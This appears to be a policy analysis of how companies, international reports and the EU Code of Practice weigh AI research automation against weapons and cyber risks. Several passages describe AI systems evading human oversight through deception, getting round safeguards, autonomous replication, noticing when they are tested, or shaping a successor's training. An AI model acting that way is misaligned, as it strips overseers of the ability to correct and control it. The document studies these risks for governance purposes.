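# How governments and international reports weigh the automation of AI research against weapons and cyber risks

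## AI research automation and the Seoul commitments of 2024

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (AI R&D), including writing and debugging code, running experiments, generating hypotheses and deciding which hypotheses deserve scarce computing power. Official texts also call this "automating AI research and development". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI progress. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement.

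When governments and AI companies list the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, they usually put two dangers ahead of the automation of AI research. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or accidents. The other is cyber offence, the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them. Many lists add loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. To manage such dangers, developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or stop.

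Weapons and cyber risks end in recognisable harms, such as an epidemic or a hospital network that stops working. Automating AI research does no such harm directly, but it could make other risks arrive sooner. If AI systems do the research, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen may arrive years earlier than it otherwise would, giving the people who test models and build defences less warning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as a reason for watching AI research in particular, warning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the automation of AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list develop "very quickly".

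How much weight research automation deserves beside weapons and cyber offence therefore depends on a claim about speed, and experts disagree about the claim.

### From copied researchers to an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that automating AI research could have an enormous effect. Alan Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and his 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

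AI systems may take over AI research before most other jobs because the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than anyone else does. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

The next step is to run many copies of a model in parallel, which a company cannot do with its best researcher. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short summary of the paper, compares the thousands of people who now work on frontier AI with the equivalent of millions more that automation could add. The estimate of millions assumes systems that match experts at research and cost about as much to run as today's.

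The enlarged automated workforce then builds a better or cheaper model, which becomes the new workforce and builds the next one. Similar feedback loops already exist, as better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but the authors think this one differs because each improvement would speed up a larger share of the work. They calculate that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

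Automation would expand the AI research workforce, but ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates for as long as that remains true. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, based on historical data, range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

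The argument depends heavily on both conditions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models, and that several other obstacles might get in the way. The most serious is computing power. Researchers test new ideas by experiment, and if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow that way. Training runs can also take three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for them. Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that the evidence is consistent with it, but that productivity gains so far have not reached the level that would set it off.

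If AI research were automated, the danger would vary by field. Attack and defence in computer security are both largely digital, so both might speed up together. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Chan and colleagues add two dangers that go beyond speed. The first is that people who no longer do the research may lose the chance, and eventually the expertise, to notice faults in the systems doing it, and a flawed model could pass its flaws to its successor. The second is that a state or company might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The first danger explains why some official lists place research automation under loss of control.

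### Reasons for doubt

The participants in CSET's workshop, who came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but agreed on little else. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about how automation will go. In one view, AI systems automate an ever larger share of the work, productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks are overcome as they appear. In another, automation rises in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.

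Others at the workshop were thinking of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a system that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people took their usual time over the remaining tenth, the whole would go only ten times faster. It is also possible that each time AI takes over one kind of task, progress will turn out to need another kind that only people can do. Research might then move very fast with humans still at the centre of it.

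Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle in advance whether progress will be fast or slow, because each camp's assumptions let it explain away the other's observations. They give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress attribute it to poor software tools that will soon be fixed. The rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. The remaining tasks may follow, or the tasks automated so far may only have been the easy ones, with clear instructions and checkable results.

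A further dispute at the workshop, more relevant to the comparison with weapons and cyber risks, was whether highly automated AI research would produce systems that are also good at biology, manufacturing or persuasion. Some participants found it self-evident that it would. Others thought that each new field would require data that is expensive to collect and slow trial and error, since even the best experts in many sciences cannot find answers by reasoning alone. If the second group is right, AI companies will be transformed before the effects spread beyond them, and governments could use the time in between. The argument that research automation brings every other danger forward holds only if the first group is at least partly right.

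Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes a different case against the idea. He argues that much of the recent improvement in models comes from a training method that rewards answers a computer can check. He accepts that this has produced real gains in mathematics and code, but argues that those gains don't show that models are improving at the other things they would need in order to improve themselves. He also expects a closed loop of self-improvement to stagnate, because copies of one model share the same training and converge on the same ideas. His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, persisting with approaches that had plainly stopped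 working.

Salvaggio is equally unimpressed by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that a year's benchmark gains at Anthropic matched what would previously have taken two years. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers and that outsiders cannot examine the rest of the case. He is right about the latter, since METR itself says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

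His other objections are strongest against the closed loop, in which models set their own direction, and weaker against the arrangement METR was assessing, a company where people choose the direction and AI systems do most of the work. A speed-up from this arrangement is better supported than a runaway explosion, and it would still matter, because doubling the pace of progress halves the time in which anyone can prepare for the next dangerous capability.

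### A test case

Official documents differ so much in form that comparing their lists of risks can mislead. Comparing what each would require of a company in the same hypothetical case is more revealing. In this case, the company's newest model does most of its AI research, and the company uses the model only internally. The model adds little to anyone's ability to build weapons or attack computers, and nothing in the case suggests that it disobeys the people who run it.

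The case is somewhat artificial, because a model that writes excellent research code would probably also find security flaws, and a regulator could then regulate it for its cyber abilities. Without those abilities, only the acceleration of research is left, so any remaining duties must come from concern about research automation or from general rules that apply to any powerful model.

### What companies and ministers agreed in Seoul

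In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

The framework centres on thresholds, the points at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A company must set these thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must also check how close its models are to the thresholds and describe what it will do when a model reaches one. The companies' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

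The Seoul commitments do not list which risks count as severe or give an example. They mention cybersecurity only as protection for a company's own unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each company decides which risks to consider severe. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should be consistent with the international agreements that its government has joined. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds.

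Ministers at the same summit were more specific. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), representatives of 27 countries and the European Union recognised two sources of severe risk. The first was a model's ability to meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The second was its ability or tendency to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. The UK government presented the statement as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

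The ministers' statement does not mention AI research automation. Its nearest phrase is about replication and adaptation, but a model that copies or alters itself without permission differs from one that designs its successor on the company's instructions and with its full approval, as in the test case. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the ministers were giving examples of severe risks rather than a complete list, and they also left out cyber offence.

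### The risks that companies chose

The Seoul commitments left the choice to the companies, and their frameworks show what they chose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. By then the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty, so many had published no framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found none from Zhipu (now Z.ai).

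Of the twelve developers, eleven covered biological, chemical or wider CBRN weapons, ten covered cyber offence and six covered research automation. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The nine developers that set capability thresholds all covered weapons and cyber offence, but three of them (Meta, G42 and xAI) left out research automation. These figures count the risks that a company said it covered, which does not mean it had worked out a threshold for each one.

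Companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's current policy, in force from July 2026, contains one of the more precise thresholds for AI research automation. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A company also crosses it if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

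Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because it means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, and Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because readers had confused the two.

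A threshold like this is harder to apply than one for weapons, because to find out whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, a company must estimate how fast progress would have gone without AI. It can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen by comparing novices who have the model with others who lack it. Assessors have struggled to agree on whether the threshold for AI progress has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for doubled progress, but said this was uncertain. The next day, as Zinner (2026)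 reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists AI self-improvement as a separate category, alongside biological and chemical threats and cybersecurity. However, according to the forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for AI research.

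### The test case under the Seoul commitments

If the imagined company had signed the Seoul commitments, they would cover its model even if it kept the model in-house, because they apply to development as well as deployment. The company would have to assess the model's risks, "as appropriate" before and during training, and take account of the context in which it develops the model. It would also have to protect the weights and publish a framework. Its other duties would depend on the thresholds it chose for itself.

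If a company chose a threshold like Anthropic's, the Seoul promise about thresholds applies in full. The company must follow the process it laid down and stop developing the model if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold. But such commitments can change. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause in these circumstances, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced it with its own plans and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approaches under all eight of its paragraphs, including the one with the promise to stop, provided that they explain their reasons publicly.

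OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development for a model at the "High" threshold, but requires the remaining safeguards only before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold, those safeguards must also be in place during development, whatever the company's plans for release. A model used only inside the company could therefore do a great deal of research before the stricter rule took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks that followed the summit, also found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. A developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

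The Seoul text does not require a signatory to set a threshold for AI research automation. A signatory with thresholds only for weapons and cyber offence could use a model continuously in its research and, if the model crossed neither threshold, still keep every commitment it made about them. It could even argue in good faith that the model poses no severe risk, since any catastrophe would come from a later model that this one helped to build.

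## The International AI Safety Report and other official assessments

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks were severe, but governments have also asked scientists to assess the evidence. The best-known assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It reviews research on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition. The report recommends no policies, so its influence comes from which risks it includes and how strong it judges the evidence for them to be.

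### A page in the first edition

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, devotes about seven pages to cyber offence and about nine to biological and chemical attacks. It has no section on the automation of AI research, which it covers mainly in about a page of the capabilities chapter, as part of a discussion of how fast AI might improve. Its section on a "global AI R&D divide" concerns the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, not automation.

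The International AI Safety Report describes language models that already help AI developers write code, choose training data and replace some of the feedback that people used to give. Its best evidence is an experiment that compared AI agents with expert engineers on open-ended problems in AI research engineering. The agents did better than the engineers when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight. The report calls the overall effect on the pace of progress "understudied". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, added a note about OpenAI's o3 model, whose test results came out after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024. He wrote that the results underlined the need to understand how developers' growing use of AI affects the speed of AI development.

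The report also lists research automation under loss of control, in a table of ten capabilities that might help an AI system undermine human control. One of them is "AI development", the ability of a system to modify itself or to develop other systems with greater capabilities. The concern here is less the speed of research than the possibility that a system capable of AI development might acquire other abilities on the list, such as deception or cyber offence. The report adds that researchers do not agree on which combination of abilities would be enough to undermine human control, and that the systems of the time could not do so.

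The claims about weapons and cyberattacks are better supported than those about automating AI research, though the gap in evidence is smaller than the gap in page counts. A model sometimes beat experts with internet access at drawing up plans for producing biological weapons, and one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. AI systems also found and exploited some security flaws on their own. But much of the research on biological weapons is classified, and it was unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

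### Forecasts in the second edition

The organisers decided that the field was moving too fast for one report a year and added shorter updates, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. Clare, Prunkl and Andriushchenko write in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the update reported new challenges in biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second, in November, covered risk management.

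The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. As before, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks have their own sections, of about seven pages each, and research automation has none. But the subject has become more prominent. The executive summary now gives AI that speeds up AI research as its example of how progress might accelerate dramatically, and the capabilities chapter discusses the possibility under its own heading.

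That discussion includes probabilities from a pilot study, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a tripling of the pace. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on projects lasting a month.

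A year after the first edition, Bengio and colleagues report much the same experimental results, with AI agents ahead of people on two-hour tasks and behind them on eight-hour ones. They caution that such tests leave out much of what makes real research slow, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait there can be to learn whether a new method has improved a model. Among the main gaps in the evidence, they list "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They don't know how much human oversight the process will need, or whether slow, large-scale experiments will slow it down. Yet they also warn that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance helps to bring about the next.

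Research automation has become slightly less prominent in the discussion of loss of control. The table of relevant capabilities has shrunk from ten entries to seven and no longer includes "AI development". This omission has little significance, because the new table is only a selection and also leaves out cyber offence, which still has a full section elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues still write that progress in automating AI research can accelerate loss of control. They also name AI research and critical infrastructure as sensitive settings in which competition may push companies to use AI with weaker safeguards.

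The lack of a separate section on research automation leaves governments with less practical guidance. The second edition's sections on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control each discuss mitigations. For instance, AI companies can detect and block malicious users to guard against cyberattacks, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons. The section on future capabilities advises governments to plan for several scenarios and watch indicators such as the rate of algorithmic innovation, but it does not discuss what companies could do to make research automation safer.

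### The UN panel, and how independent these reports are

The United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that policymakers need evidence to govern, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

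The panel has a much wider remit than the International AI Safety Report. Its seven domains cover topics such as health, education, the economy, human rights and child safety, and none is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or research automation. Weapons and cyberattacks would most naturally fall under the domain that includes security, and research automation under "AI science, advances & trajectories". If so, the panel's outline divides these topics the same way as both editions of the International AI Safety Report, treating research automation as a question about progress and weapons and cyberattacks as questions about harm. The warning about safeguards does not depend on research automation, but it would become more urgent if automation sped up progress.

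Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people and institutions are involved. Bengio chaired both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and he and the journalist Maria Ressa issued a joint message on the release of the UN panel's report. At least a dozen writers worked on both editions, and the UK's AI institute supplied part of the secretariat for each. However, Bengio's influence probably does not explain why research automation gets little space, since he co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, which shows his concern about the subject.

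### From a set of tests to a primer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, runs its own tests on models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work on more than 30 systems.

On open-ended biology questions, models first passed the average for people with PhDs in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. They could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the whole design. In cyber security, models completed about 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and later completed half of them. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could do cyber tasks requiring more than ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

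AISI also tested AI research, but only in simplified form and as part of a wider set of autonomy tests. These tests also covered self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and the skills that more dangerous abilities would build on. The autonomy milestone AISI highlighted was in ordinary software work. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. This is relevant to AI research, much of which is software engineering, but it does not show how much models speed up a company's research.

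Within a year the institute was giving research automation much more attention, and AISI's *Technical primer*, dated 30 November 2026, is entirely about the subject. It describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI warns that automation could hasten the capabilities needed for cyber offence and biological misuse, and that progress might outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI therefore treats research automation as a possible cause of the two dangers it has measured most closely, rather than as a separate risk competing with them for attention. It also notes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, and that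 progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The AISI primer is partly meant to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of the automation of AI research. This evidence is harder to get than evidence about biological risks because it concerns what happens inside companies. Testing a finished model from outside will not reveal what share of a company's research AI does with little supervision, how much computing power its experiments use, or how long it takes to turn a new idea into a better model.

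The subjects also overlap more than the headings suggest. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from AISI's chemical and biological team, describes a test in which coding agents try to re-create specialised AI models for biology from limited information. Some developers withhold details of such models to prevent misuse, and an agent that could fill in the missing details would defeat that precaution. The task is AI research, but the team tests it because of biological risk.

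### Whether unequal evidence explains the unequal space

One defence of the official reports is that they give more space to the risks with more evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence robust for some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but say that knowledge of risks that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Studies in biology have directly compared people with and without AI. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, which produces live virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that just over half of the AI group did.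 Anthropic ran its own comparison using tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and Bengio and colleagues report that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models.

Evidence on cyber offence comes from contests and real attacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion.

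Bengio and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the evidence on both weapons and cyber risks. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing whether AI helps people make real weapons, so they use harmless substitutes, and someone who can write a good protocol may still be far from able to carry it out. Cyberattacks have become more frequent, but better detection might account for part of the increase. The evidence that AI can help attackers, and that some already use it, is clearer than the evidence of how much harm it has added.

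The evidence on research automation comes mostly from one company. Anthropic's own figure of 26% measures how much of its research AI systems did with little supervision, not how much faster the work went. METR's estimate that the pace of progress there had doubled addresses speed, but it rests partly on redacted evidence. The summer 2026 experiment is evidence on the other side, since its agents managed the engineering but not the research. None of these compares the progress of a company that has AI with that of a similar company without it, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrange such a comparison.

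So the evidence on research automation is weaker, and it was even weaker when the two editions of the International AI Safety Report appeared. Anthropic's figure was only 1% in March 2026, a month after the second edition. The evidence published before December 2025 was little more than a benchmark, some forecasts and a theory.

Weak evidence cannot fully explain why research automation has no section of its own, because loss of control has one in both editions. In the second edition, that section runs to about eight pages, slightly more than the one on cyberattacks, even though Bengio and colleagues state that current systems cannot cause loss of control and that experts disagree about whether future systems ever will. Bengio and colleagues also say that they concentrate on emerging risks because the need to act on incomplete evidence is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest".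 By that standard, research automation is a strong candidate for a section.

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report classify risks by how the harm comes about: misuse, malfunction, or disruption to society from widespread use. Research automation fits none of these categories well, since its main effect is to change how soon the other dangers arrive, so a chapter on the pace of progress is a reasonable place for it. But governments often use such reports as lists of dangers to prepare for, and they could easily overlook one that appears mainly in that chapter.

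The amount of evidence also depends on what governments decide to measure. AISI has its figure of 4.7 because it recruited people and ran the study. It could run a similar study on AI research, giving some researchers access to a model and withholding it from others, to measure the effect on individual productivity. To measure the effect on a whole company's progress, it would need the company's internal records.

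### What a government would learn about the test case

None of the official assessments imposes a duty on the hypothetical company whose in-house model does most of its AI research. They matter only for what a government could learn from them once it had heard about the model.

The sections on weapons and cyberattacks would give little reason to worry, and AISI's tests in those fields would presumably find nothing alarming, but its autonomy tests would show an unusually capable model. The AISI primer would direct attention to the model's successors, which might acquire dangerous abilities sooner than testers expect. In the forecasts from Bengio and colleagues, the relevant number would probably be the superforecasters' 18%, because a model that does most of a company's research may well outperform people on month-long projects. The work on rebuilding biological tools gives another reason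 for caution, because a model this good at AI research might be able to re-create a specialised tool that its developer had withheld, even if the model knew little about pathogens.

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues would have the government consider whether the model has the abilities to undermine control, whether it tends to use them, and whether its surroundings give it the opportunity. The model has at least some of the abilities. There is no evidence that it tends to use them, but this is less reassuring than it used to be, because models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested. Its surroundings are the most worrying factor. A model that runs a company's experiments needs access to large amounts of computing power and permission to execute code, and it may be able to influence how its successor is trained. The government could usefully ask the company what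 access and permissions the model has, but it might never learn that the model exists, because the model is unreleased and the assessments don't require anyone to disclose it.

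## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is binding, unlike the official assessments. It places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to meet those duties. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, whereas the Seoul commitments listed none. The first draft of the Code listed AI research automation as a separate risk, but the second draft removed it from the list.

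### Legal standing

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Providers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, "including their sources", that may come from developing, selling or using the models.

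A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer, through businesses that build on the model, to their customers.

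Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act. The Act's duties that the Code covers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code is not conclusive proof.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. The rules on systemic risk are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The chairs said in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had written these rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might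 soon cover hundreds of models.

### The four steps

A signatory first identifies risks. It must always include the four "specified" systemic risks, which are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model could pose and decide which are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as forecasts and records of past incidents, and tests the model, usually with the help of independent evaluators. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

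The company compares the results with criteria it has set in advance, allowing a safety margin for uncertainties such as later improvements in the model. If the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and start again from the first step. According to CSET, the company repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it.

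Signatories therefore still set their own limits, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they have less freedom with the four specified risks. For each of these, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

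Listing a risk may also affect whether companies measure it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the four listed risks and no others.

### Research automation in the drafts

In November 2024, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the "automated use of models for AI Research and Development". The chairs included the last because it "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and might lead to unpredictable developments in the most capable models. The main concern was therefore speed, and the draft listed automated research separately from loss of control.

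The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) followed in December and cut the list to five. The chairs moved research automation into the category "loss of human oversight", as an example of a capability that might contribute to that risk. They kept the warning that it could greatly accelerate AI research. They also added research automation to a separate list of risk sources, which can give rise to a systemic risk alone or in combination.

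The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March, removed discrimination from the list, leaving four risks. It also restored the name "loss of control" and changed its description of research automation. The concern was now that autonomous AI research might lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of powerful models "without adequate risk mitigations". The draft no longer included the phrase about greatly accelerating research, but the harm it described could still follow even if every model obeyed its developer, since a company might build its next model before the safeguards were ready.

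The final text defines loss of control more narrowly, covering only people losing control of a model. It lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one of several ways this might happen. The definition no longer mentions AI research and development by name. Appendix 1.3.1 does, listing "capabilities to automate AI research and development" eleventh among fourteen capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk.

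Offensive cyber capabilities and CBRN capabilities are first and second on the same list of risk sources, but each also has a matching specified risk. For example, a model's ability to write an exploit is a source, and the large-scale attack it enables is the risk. Research automation is a source with no matching risk, and its closest connection to the specified risks is through loss of control.

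### The reasons for the change

The chairs explained the changes in each draft, but their notes on the second and third drafts do not discuss research automation specifically, and neither does their statement on the final Code. The closest remark, in the second draft, is that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves" but should be considered in analysing risks. This explains why the chairs added research automation to the sources of risk, but not why they put the remaining concern under human oversight instead of giving it a category based on the harm that acceleration might do.

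The second draft also gives the considerations the chairs used to choose the listed risks. Some of these seem to support listing research automation, such as whether harm could arrive faster than safeguards and whether it could cascade. The practical considerations probably supported it less, including whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk and whether existing work had shown that companies could assess it. In 2024 there was little evidence on research automation and no settled way to measure it.

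Some of the pressure came from the consultation. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, argued in its response, *EU AI Act* (2024), that the item on AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at best a risk factor for other risks. It published the response on 12 December 2024, and the European Commission dates the second draft, which makes a similar remark about capabilities, to 19 December. The timing suggests that the response may have influenced the draft, but the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and did not credit the idea to anyone.

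Hugging Face had also dismissed loss of control as speculative, but the chairs kept that category and moved research automation into it. When the third draft came out, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard and proposed moving it to the list of optional risks, but the chairs did not move it. Hugging Face had an interest in a shorter list because it speaks for small and open developers, who would find it expensive to assess risks that have no agreed tests, though that interest doesn't make its point about research automation wrong.

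Civil-liberties groups had a different complaint. Responding to the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list neglected present threats to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (March 2025), CDT protested that discrimination and privacy were missing from the mandatory list. Either camp could easily give up research automation, because it was among the more speculative risks on the list and had not yet harmed any identifiable group of people.

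### Whether an accelerator belongs on the list

There is a good legal argument for the final arrangement. The Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and faster research is not a harm. It can also be useful, as the chairs noted of many of the capabilities on their list of sources. The Act also requires that a systemic risk can spread along the value chain, but a model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers and no businesses building on it. Any harm will probably come through a later model, which the company will have to assess before selling it in the EU. Listing research automation as well could mean assessing the same harm twice.

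But the other specified risks also depend on what happens after the model is used. The Code defines both CBRN and cyber offence as risks from "enabling" attacks, which people then have to carry out. Research automation is further from the harm, since a second model comes between the first model and the attack, but this is a difference of degree. Research automation also fits several features that the Code associates with systemic risks, including harm that may outpace safeguards and the ability to trigger other systemic risks.

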